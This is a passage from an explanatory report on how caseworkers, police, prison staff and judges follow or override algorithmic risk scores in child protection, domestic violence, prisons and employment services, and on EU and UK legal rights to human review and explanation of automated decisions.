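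This is a serious possibility, and a national comparison can reveal problems that a study of one cooperative county would miss. But the study infers deference from what happened later, without observing anyone use a score. Substantiation rates could also fall if tools directed investigators to families with long histories and real problems whose latest allegation was hard to prove. Counties may also have changed other policies when they adopted a tool, such as how much evidence an investigator needs. Longer investigations could mean wasted effort or more careful work.

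The local studies also fit poorly with this explanation. If teams routinely accepted the scores, their investigations should have shifted towards high-scoring cases, and in Grimon and Mills' trial they did not. In Allegheny County they did shift, but the outcome was the opposite of the national one. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the share of referrals that led to an investigation with no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both Black and white children. Counties that invite researchers in may manage their tools unusually well, so their results don't rule out routine deference elsewhere. Finding it would require a study of an ordinary county where staff are short of time and no researcher helped to introduce the tool.

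### Who reduces racial disparities?

Two groups of researchers seem to disagree about what reduced racial disparities in Allegheny County. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues credit the workers in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the introduction of the tool.

The two studies compared workers' decisions made with the tool to different alternatives. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared them to what would have happened if the tool had made every decision, which the county never intended. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them to screening before the tool was introduced. Workers using the tool can therefore produce less disparity than either the tool alone or workers without it.

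The 2026 version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study covers 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, nearly all from before the pandemic and before the county widened its low-risk rule. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among referrals with the highest scores, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or about 65%. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals, which again suggests that the county's default contributed more to the reduction than the score itself did.

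The gap in removals from home within three months also fell, by 1.7 percentage points or nearly half, though this estimate is less certain. The gap presumably fell because investigators visited a different set of families. To check whether narrowing the gap had harmed children, the researchers counted referrals that screeners closed but where a court removed a child within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This is encouraging, but removal is both what the tool predicts and how success is measured here, and the same doubts about race apply to both uses.

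Cheng and Chouldechova found no remaining link between race and screening decisions after the tool was introduced, once they accounted for the allegation, the caller and other details. They warn that the system may still be biased, because race may affect who gets reported and what is in the records.

In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that staff without the tool were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and that the difference almost vanished when staff had the tool. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children also appeared smaller when staff had the tool, but these reductions could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a command in their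 statistical software.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once the outcomes are separated. Decisions, injuries, new reports and confirmed allegations can all move in different directions, and only decisions show whether staff followed a score. The effect on decisions still varied from place to place:

| Place | Who decides | Effect of the score on high-risk cases |
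|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | One screener, who needs a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring cases | Investigations rose from 58% to 71% |
| Douglas County | A team that reaches a view before it sees the score | Investigations rose slightly |
| Grimon and Mills' county | A team of about five that sees the score during its discussion | No increase in investigations |
| Haim and Vaithianathan' county | A team of up to four with the score on a dashboard | No clear change |
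| Northampton County | Supervisors choosing cases for closer scrutiny | More placements and services |

Decisions moved least in the three places where teams discuss cases. In a team, anyone who wants to follow a surprising score has to give colleagues a reason, and someone may know why the score is misleading. But none of these teams needed permission to disagree with the tool, whereas screeners in Allegheny County did, so it is impossible to tell whether discussion kept the teams independent or the approval rule pushed Allegheny's screeners towards the score. An agency could find out by applying the same rule to some teams and not others. In their trial, Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams used the tool more fairly, but the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

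Access to the original records is a better-supported explanation. Allegheny's screeners could see the jail booking that the model had counted as zero. In Colorado, staff could look up nearly everything the model used, and they also knew the allegation, which the model did not use. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour may have been essential, because staff knew what they could add. These results may not apply to an office where the score replaces the file, or where staff have two minutes per case and no time to open it. Screeners there could not have noticed Allegheny's missing records.

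The developers' involvement is another possible explanation, since agencies and researchers both have reasons to want a tool to succeed. Vaithianathan, whose team built the Allegheny and Douglas tools, co-wrote both the favourable study of race in Allegheny and the study with Haim. The latter reports small and fading effects for a tool with the same target, method and number of predictors as Douglas County's. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the centre that built the tool also supplied the scores and the random assignments. However, the trial's main outcome came from hospital records that the developers did not control, which makes the result easier to trust. The researchers who analysed the Douglas County transcripts had no part in building the tool and found that it changed very little.

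Experience has so far explained little of the disagreement, since the gap between Allegheny's senior and junior screeners was small. But child protection agencies lose staff quickly, and the people who learned to read a family's records without a score will eventually leave. A county could prepare for that by hiding the score on a random share of referrals until the screener has recorded a decision. New staff would practice judging cases from the records, and managers would see early if screeners were losing that ability.

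## Override rates in policing, prisons, courts and employment services

Staff in Allegheny County closed about a third of the referrals that the first version of their tool labelled "mandatory screen-in". According to a widely repeated figure, Spanish police leave unchanged about 95% of the risk levels that software assigns to victims of domestic violence. The rules in the two places also differ, so these rates alone don't show that American screeners think more independently than Spanish police. An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing what officers may change, in which direction, and what burden an override places on them.

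### VioGén: a risk level that police can only raise

In July 2007, Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén, which estimates the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she has reported him for violence. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the current rules for police.

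An officer fills in a form about the reported violence, the man, the woman and their relationship, marking each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. The officer should check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and must complete an assessment before the woman leaves the police station. The software adds up the weights of the indicators marked present and converts the total into a risk level. In an earlier version of the form, a total of 21 meant low risk and 22 meant medium risk.

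The Spanish auditing organisation Eticas studied the system without access to the ministry's data. According to its report *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the developers chose cut-offs for that version that were intended to place few women who would be attacked again in the lowest level, rate most serious cases above medium, and match the numbers at each level to the resources available for protection. A "low" rating therefore partly reflects how many women the police had the resources to protect more closely. In 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were at the two lowest levels, and fewer than 1% were at the two highest.

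Each risk level requires police to take certain protective measures and follow a timetable. After the first follow-up, they must reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days, a high-risk case within seven days and an extreme-risk case within 72 hours. An officer who raises the risk level therefore increases colleagues' workload as well as the woman's protection.

Under the rules that took effect on 30 June 2025, police can raise the automatic level but cannot lower it. They may raise it when they think the woman needs better protection because of signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. An officer who only thinks the formula gives too little weight to a threat already marked on the form seems to have no ground for raising the level. The level can still fall at a later reassessment if the answers change.

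The ban on lowering a level is easy to justify because wrongly reducing a woman's protection could get her killed. But it also lowers the override rate without making officers less alert. Suppose the formula rates 50 of 1,000 women too low and 50 too high, and officers notice half of the errors of each kind. If they could correct both kinds, they would change 50 levels, or 5%. If they can only raise levels, they will change 25, or 2.5%, and 75 errors will remain instead of 50. Most of those errors give women more protection than they need. That is the safer mistake, but the extra protection takes police time away from the 25 women still rated too low.

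### Where the 95% figure comes from

Eticas takes the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. A 2018 book by the system's developers, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, cites the same work and puts agreement at around 95%. Since then the ministry has introduced new forms, then a new platform and the 2025 rules, so the figure is a poor guide to what police do now.

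The rules at the time of the original count are also unclear. Eticas wrote in 2022 that officers could only raise a level. But according to the developers' book, the software displayed a summary of the answers and a prompt for the officer to agree or disagree. An officer who disagreed could choose whichever level seemed most appropriate and give reasons. If officers could also lower levels in 2014, a 5% rate of change suggests more agreement with the software than it would if they could only raise them.

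At one point, Eticas also treats the 95% as a share of officers, concluding that they are "delegating their agency onto the system". The 95% is a share of assessments, so it could result from many officers never changing a level and a few changing one every week.

Officers can also change the result without it counting as an override, by filling in the form again. They can do this until they send the file to the court, for up to 72 hours. Suppose an officer is worried about a woman whose first result was low. He phones her sister, learns that the man has threatened suicide, changes "unknown" to "yes" and gets a medium result. Because he accepts the new level, the records would show agreement, even though he corrected the first result. The ministry wants the form to work this way, because more complete answers make the result more accurate. But an officer who wants a particular level could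 also get it by interpreting doubtful answers generously.

Accepting a low risk rating can have fatal consequences. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a 32-year-old woman in Madrid, as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, was released the next day, and killed her seven weeks later. The Star also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Even a good tool used for hundreds of thousands of women will rate some as low risk who are later killed, so the case cannot show whether police would have done better without it.

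Such deaths have happened repeatedly since 2007, according to *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Critics told the group that few police are trained in gender violence and some rely blindly on the algorithm's result. Some victims' organisations reject the idea of a low score, because an abuser may see a police report as a challenge.

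The ministry has partly accepted that objection. Its 2025 rules abolish the lowest level, "not appreciated", because women at that level had sometimes suffered serious attacks. "Low" now means the risk expected for an average known victim, rather than for an average woman. This label is more accurate, though an officer in a hurry may still read "low" as "safe".

In May 2025 Andalusia agreed to bring its regional units into the new version of VioGén, according to a notice in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (*Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica*, 2025).

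### RisCanvi: agreement when most ratings are low

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will harm himself, be violent in prison, break the terms of his sentence, reoffend or reoffend violently. A team at the University of Barcelona began work on it in 2009 at the Catalan government's request. Its conclusions about reoffending go into the report that a judge receives when a prisoner applies for parole, according to Euronews (2024).

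Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit published by the Catalan justice department, explains the calculation. The short form for violence in prison starts with whether the man is serving a sentence, which subtracts three points. A history of violence adds three, as do earlier misconduct in prison and problems with drugs or alcohol. A lack of money adds two. For a sentenced man with a violent history and no money, the total is:

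−3 + 3 + 2 = 2

The cut-off for high risk is 5, so he is rated low. If he were awaiting trial instead, nothing would be subtracted and his total would reach the cut-off. Staff who see only "high" or "low" don't know this, so they can't judge whether the difference makes sense in his case.

Prison professionals make the final decision and do not have to agree with RisCanvi, but their evaluation seems to match its result in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Some of that agreement would occur even if staff never looked at the result. Most RisCanvi ratings are low, and most of the events it predicts are uncommon. In the audit's data, prisoners harmed themselves within six months of 1.6% of assessments and were violent in prison after 13%. Suppose the tool rates 90% of prisoners low, and staff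 also rate 90% low but choose them without any regard to the tool. They will still agree on 82% of prisoners:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Separate override rates for high and low ratings would be more useful than a single overall rate. If a tool rates most people low, the overall rate can be small even if staff reject many of its high ratings.

High agreement with the formula is also less reassuring if the formula is out of date. *Informe Tiresias* found that experts had chosen the weights for three of the five risks in 2010, and nobody had fully revised them since. The other two risks used weights and cut-offs from May 2017. Two academics who found mismatches in some of the predictions want the government to improve the risk factors rather than just move the cut-offs. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, the justice department replied that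 the audit had found a "robust predictive capacity", comparable to similar tools abroad. Both may be right, since a formula can predict fairly well on average even if some of its factors are badly chosen.

A rating can also be wrong because staff haven't updated it. They normally reassess prisoners every six months, and must do so sooner after a first act of aggression or a marked change in behaviour. Mas d'Enric prison suspended a man from kitchen work after a fight, then let him return to the kitchen in January 2024. That March he killed a woman who worked there. The prison had broken the reassessment protocol, according to Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member*. A missed reassessment doesn't show up in the override rate, because it produces no rating for staff to accept or reject.

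### Swedish caseworkers who departed more often

Caseworkers at Sweden's Public Employment Service depart from their algorithm's recommendations more often than Spanish police seem to. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, the economist Lovisa Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. On average, the caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases.

The algorithm uses 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It then recommends independent search, job search assistance from a private company, or intensive support such as training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score behind it, and meets the jobseeker remotely before deciding. The effort needed to disagree depends on the recommendation:

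| Algorithm recommends | Caseworker prefers | What the caseworker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Job search assistance | Independent search or intensive support | Record a reason |
| Independent search or intensive support | Job search assistance | Get approval from a committee |
| Independent search | Intensive support | Nothing further |
| Intensive support | Independent search | Nothing further |

The agency also strongly advised caseworkers against overriding a recommendation of job search assistance. They were allowed to correct a jobseeker's information and run the algorithm again, which could change the result without an override.

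The 13.5% covers only the choice between independent search and any kind of programme. The agency's data had no single record of the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred it, mostly from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If a caseworker followed a recommendation of intensive support but the course began in the fourth month, the case could count as a departure, so the true rate of disagreement may be lower. The 13.5% and the Spanish 5% do not measure the same behaviour.

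The algorithm made many errors for caseworkers to correct. According to the agency, it classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on information about a jobseeker's postcode area because the agency had limited data on individuals. A manual check also found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or full-time study missing from the registers used to train the algorithm. One might expect a caseworker who has just spoken to the jobseeker to be more accurate.

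### Did the departures help jobseekers?

Rambjer tested the departures against the agency's two aims, which are to give programmes to the people least likely to find work on their own and to raise employment. These aims can conflict. A man who has been out of work for years may need help most but gain little from interview practice, while a woman who keeps failing interviews may gain a great deal from it, although she would probably have found work eventually.

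To test the first aim, Rambjer looked at people left to look for work on their own. If more of them find work, caseworkers have done better at reserving programmes for those who need them. This test has the same selective labels problem as in child protection, because nobody knows whether a person sent on a programme would have found work without it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way around this problem for US bail hearings, and Rambjer applied it to Sweden. It works there because jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker will take it, so caseworkers see similar mixtures of people. The method looks only at jobseekers whom the algorithm would leave to search alone. Suppose some caseworkers leave 80% of this group to search alone, and 62% of the people they leave get jobs. Other caseworkers leave 90%, and 61% of the people they leave get jobs. Extending the line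 through these points to 100% gives 60%, an estimate of the share of the group who would have got jobs if every caseworker had followed the algorithm. The estimate depends on the line staying straight beyond the data, so Rambjer also tried curves.

In the real data, the employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure. Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm therefore moved programmes away from the people at greatest risk of staying unemployed.

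This doesn't prove that caseworkers were bad at predicting who would find work. The jobseekers they left to search alone because of recorded good job prospects did better than a random selection. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well. That is plausible, but beating a random selection is a low standard for someone who has interviewed the jobseeker.

Jobseekers who happened to get a caseworker who overrode the algorithm more often were less likely to find work, even when Rambjer left out people still on a programme at the follow-up. If caseworkers were choosing the people who would benefit most from a programme, employment should have risen. But the follow-up lasted at most 12 months, which may be too short for the benefits of training to appear.

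Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm's recommendations also changed who received help. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, compared with people born in Sweden. Caseworkers reduced this imbalance by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers on programmes. In the first year, employment fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

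### Judges and bail

Bail hearings are closer to a pure prediction problem, because detention prevents a defendant from missing court and so has the most effect on those most likely to miss it. Judges have more legal training and independence than Swedish caseworkers, but Angelova and colleagues found that judges' departures from algorithmic recommendations made decisions less accurate on average, according to Rambjer.

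But judges consider more than risk, and a test of accuracy counts every release that ends in a missed hearing as a mistake, even if the judge released the defendant for the sake of their children. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against overrides that judges justify by claiming to know better who will return to court than against overrides they justify by the harm of detention.

Averages can also hide skilled individuals. A fifth of Swedish caseworkers beat the algorithm, even though departures from it did harm overall. Banning all departures would prevent the harmful ones, but the agency would also lose these caseworkers' good decisions. It could instead use past results to find out which kinds of departure usually help, though it would need many decisions from each caseworker to distinguish skill from luck.

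### When there is a limited supply of overrides

An officer who thinks a case deserves different treatment may still follow the recommendation because overrides are limited. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this mathematically, using a hypothetical caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides and must decide whether to use one now or save it for a later case.

Suppose she has one override and two decisions left. Half of all decisions offer nothing to gain from an override, and in the other half the average gain is 10 points of welfare. If she saves her override for the last decision, it will be worth on average:

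½ × 10 = 5 points

She should therefore use it now only if the gain exceeds 5. If every gain were twice as large, her threshold would also double, and she would use overrides just as often. But if most gains are small and a few are enormous, such as getting a family away from immediate danger, she should wait for one of the enormous ones. If the gains are all similar, she has little reason to wait.

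In this model, a caseworker may have a low override rate because she is careful with a scarce resource. The low rate does not show that she trusts the recommendations, since she may be following them in several cases where she would have preferred something else.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign people to emergency shelters or to scarcer transitional housing. They inferred a usual rule from past assignments and counted departures from it, so these departures were not rejections of on-screen advice. Departures towards a type of housing rose when people had recently moved out of it and fell when it was full. Departures were also more common on Mondays and early in the financial year. These patterns fit the model, but staff schedules could explain the Monday and early-year increases, and caseworkers cannot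 assign people to housing that has no free places.

### Why some officers depart more than others

The formal rules explain part of the difference between these systems. Spain allows officers to change the algorithm's assessment only to increase protection, which guards against leaving a woman in danger. Sweden required caseworkers to get a committee's approval before overriding the algorithm to give someone job search assistance from a private company, which helped the agency control who got this contracted service. Neither rule was designed to find out when officers' judgment is better than the software's.

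Without such rules, officers may ignore a tool, which limits both the harm and the good it can do. In a randomised pilot that Rambjer describes, an employment service gave some caseworkers recommendations about which programmes to use. The caseworkers followed so few of the recommendations that the pilot found no significant difference in employment.

Fear of blame is a common explanation for deference, but the Spanish case shows why its effects are hard to predict. An officer who raises a woman's risk level is unlikely to face criticism if nothing happens to her, so fear of missing a danger should lead officers to raise levels often. Yet they seem to make few changes of any kind, perhaps because following the software also protects them. An officer who accepts a low level can show that he followed the ministry's procedure. Raising levels also takes police time, and managers may object if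 an officer does it often. The existing figures don't distinguish these motives from honest agreement with the software.

Swedish caseworkers have less reason to fear blame. If a caseworker wrongly leaves a jobseeker to search alone, the jobseeker may lose months of work. But jobseekers have no personal caseworker, so they will probably discuss the problem with someone else at their next meeting. That could make overriding the algorithm feel safer, and could also explain why caseworkers don't learn which overrides were mistakes.

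There is little evidence on how workload affects override rates. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic result when the pandemic increased their work. Deference under pressure is a reasonable explanation, but lockdowns also changed which women could reach a police station and what they reported. Officers may have agreed with the software more often because the cases were different.

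Decisions also vary among officials with the same professional status. Swedish caseworkers who did the same job under the same rules, and saw similar jobseekers, left anywhere from 71% to 97% of them to search alone. Rambjer notes that bail judges' decisions varied to a similar degree. Within a single agency, what happens to a person can therefore depend heavily on which official takes the case, even when all of them see the same algorithm's advice.

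## Legal rights to human review, reasons and appeal

A family whose file contains a stranger's jail record, or a jobseeker whose caseworker made an odd choice, may want someone else to review the case. European data protection law gives people extra rights when software alone has made an important decision about them. Agencies nearly always reply that a person made the decision, so many disputes are about how much that person contributed.

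### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly have to rely on such a law, since a benefit claimant has no contract with the state and little freedom to refuse consent.

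Taken literally, the word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because an agency can have an employee approve every automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

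The Court held that calculating a probability can itself be a "decision", because the term covers acts that significantly affect a person. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it significantly affected the woman because lenders drew strongly on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore an automated decision, even if a person at the bank signed the refusal letter.

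The Court wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not have done so because it generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, which helps people who don't know that an agency has scored them.

### When does an officer draw strongly on a score?

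Suppose a European county used the tool from the invented case, which gave the boy a score of 17 and required a supervisor's approval to close the report. The score is an automated prediction about his family. An investigation would probably count as a significant effect, because officials question the child, inspect the home and may then ask a court to remove him. It is harder to determine whether the screener draws strongly on the score.

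A court could start by checking how often the outcome follows the score. In Allegheny County, which European law does not cover, staff investigated 82% of referrals with the high-risk label under the later rules. That is less than "almost all". But they had investigated only 51% of similar referrals before the tool existed, so the label may have decided whether a large minority of these families were investigated.

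Agreement and influence can point in opposite directions, as two invented offices show:

| Office | High scorers investigated when staff can't see the score | High scorers investigated when they can |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 95% |
| Second | 40% | 70% |

The score adds 30 investigations per 100 families in the second office and only two in the first, although the first looks more automated because its staff act on nearly every high score. A court that looked only at how often staff agree with the score would protect families in the first office instead of those in the second, where the score has more effect.

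A court should also examine each kind of result separately. A poor credit score nearly always led to a refusal, but a good one did not guarantee a loan. Spanish police can raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so a high rating binds them and a low one does not. (A separate EU directive, with a similar rule, covers police work.)

German courts differ over what a claimant must prove, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score had determined lenders' decisions unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. A month later the regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk of such influence. Bayreuth's approach would suit claims against public agencies well, because the agency, not the claimant, holds the records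 of how often its officers depart from a score.

Austria has produced the closest test of a public triage tool. Its Public Employment Service developed software to assess jobseekers' prospects, and the data protection authority banned it in 2020. Two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court issued a ruling on the tool that led to a fresh review (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that the tool complied with the GDPR because advisers kept full decision-making authority, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court overturned the ban and relied on the advisers' power to override the software.

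People who have the power to override a score may not do so. The banks in SCHUFA were also free to ignore a poor score, but the Court looked at what they did in practice. The Austrian ban had effectively shut the tool down, so the judges probably had little evidence of how advisers would treat its results in routine work. If the service now uses the tool, the share of results that advisers change, and whether those changes are sensible, would be better evidence than their job description.

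Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed redrafting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped that proposal.

### What counts as an explanation

In the next important case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting that her credit was very good.

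In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit a company had assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not readily understand either. The explanation had to show her which of her data the company had used. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge" the decision.

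The boy's father might receive this explanation: "The score was 17. Without your night in jail it would have been 14, and the screener could have closed the report without asking a supervisor." If another man spent that night in jail, the father would now know what to dispute. A printout of several hundred variables and their weights would contain the same information, but he would probably never find it.

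An explanation of this kind shows which entry affected the prediction, but not whether it should have. The father would not learn that the tool predicts whether a court will remove a child rather than whether the child will be harmed. "Procedure and principles" should also cover what the tool predicts, because he cannot sensibly contest a prediction without knowing that.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse access. A company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally ruled out access whenever it would reveal a business secret. Public agencies more often refuse access because they fear people will game the system. The judgment does not address that reason, and the GDPR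 allows legislatures to restrict access for purposes such as preventing crime.

A larger limitation is that the Court was interpreting a right tied to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If an agency persuades a court that its officers really decide, the family can still ask for a copy of its data and have errors corrected, but it may have no right under the GDPR to learn how the software used that data.

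### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. Under Article 86, people can ask an agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even when an official makes the decision, if it is based on the system's output. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must also be on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and several tasks in policing, migration and asylum. Article 26 requires agencies to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make a decision about them.

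These duties will not apply to many rule-based tools, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people wrote. Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 would not have counted as AI, although few AI systems have harmed benefit claimants as much.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of this bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

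Naming automation bias gives a claimant or inspector something specific to ask about, but awareness alone is a weak remedy. A warning did not stop participants in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment from discriminating. A caseworker with 60 files a day can know about automation bias and still lack the time to open the original documents. The duty to provide support may therefore be more valuable than the duty to promote awareness, if regulators interpret support to include time.

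The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to set later starting dates, including for the duty to inform people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Under the agreement, the duties for the listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so people will probably have to wait for that too.

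### The UK replaces a ban with a right of challenge

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, agencies may let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect a person. They must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

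Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change in UK rules on automated decisions as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A prohibition requires an agency to justify its software before it affects anyone, while a right of challenge applies only after the decision, and only if the person notices the mistake and has the energy to dispute it. Victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme could also dispute their debts, but many never saw the letter about them.

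The Act sets a different test for each kind of public body:

| Who makes the decision | When the protections apply |
|---|---|
| Most agencies and companies | There is no meaningful human involvement, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect |
| Police and others enforcing criminal law | There is no meaningful human involvement, and the effect is adverse |
| Intelligence services | The process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision |

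The intelligence services' test is much easier to satisfy, because a decision falls outside the rule if an official has an opportunity to intervene, even if they never use it. For everyone else, the human involvement must be "meaningful". The Act does not define that word, but it requires people applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, deciding whether a particular kind of check counts, so a future government could rule out token checks or approve them.

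Police can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, though the suspect may never learn of the reconsideration.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the regulator will look for a reviewer who understands the system's logic and limitations, considers the relevant data, and has the authority and discretion to change the result before it takes effect. The reviewer should do this in every case, because spot checks leave the remaining decisions without human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The agency should also record how the reviewer was involved. IPIC's log would not show this, because it records who accepted a recommendation and when.

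The ICO has reason to give specific guidance on meaningful human involvement, because its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently. The consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. The final guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

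### Which decision does the human make?

A companion chapter, ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), gives an example that could be very important for triage, in which a hospital uses software to predict how urgently patients need care and sorts them accordingly. If no human is meaningfully involved in the sorting, the ICO treats it as an automated decision, even though medical staff presumably see the patients afterwards. The ICO also warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point.

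Agencies that say a human always decides may be making that mistake. In the earlier example of 100 people competing for 35 homes under strict ranking, a housing officer could study the files of all 35 successful applicants and reject any she thought unsuitable. But the software's ranking alone would still determine the outcome for the 50 people in the lowest category, whose files nobody would open. An agency could have officers examine the low-ranked files before the homes run out, though that would take up much of the time the ranking was supposed to save.

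The draft guidance may also exempt rule-based tools, because software that only applies a simple rule written by a person may not be making a decision at all. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. This reasoning is sensible for cards, because the person who wrote the rule knew exactly what it would do. It is much less convincing for a tool that combines nationality, criminal record, health and travel documents to produce a ranked list, because nobody who wrote the rules considered how they would work together for a particular person.

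Summaries are another borderline case. The ICO thinks that using generative AI to summarise a meeting will rarely have a significant effect. But a summary of an asylum interview could have a very large effect if it leaves out the fact on which the claim depends. The officer still decides the claim, so the asylum seeker would have to show that the officer relied on the summary so heavily that the officer's involvement was no longer meaningful. That would be hard to show without seeing the summary.

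### IPIC and the people who don't know about it

Rights to reasons and review are of little use to someone who doesn't know a tool was involved. IPIC's pilot began in 2016, but the earliest public reference Privacy International could find was in a 2021 report by the chief inspector of borders. In November 2021 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked the Home Office for documents about the tool and received a heavily redacted data protection assessment and no training materials.

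Privacy International made its own request in October 2023. It asked what caseworkers see when IPIC makes a recommendation, and whether the Home Office used IPIC for certain decisions, including removal directions and bail. The Home Office refused to answer the first question and answered no to the second, without explaining what it did use the tool for. Privacy International complained to the ICO, which had to issue a formal notice to get the department's response. In October 2024, the Home Office released the list of data that IPIC uses and redacted versions of the user guides. Much of what outsiders know about the tool's accept and reject screens comes from those guides.

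The Home Office kept the rest secret to prevent gaming. According to Privacy International, the Home Office argued that migrants could make "spurious claims" to get a low priority. Privacy International replied that, to do this, migrants would need to know how much weight each factor carried and be able to control that factor.

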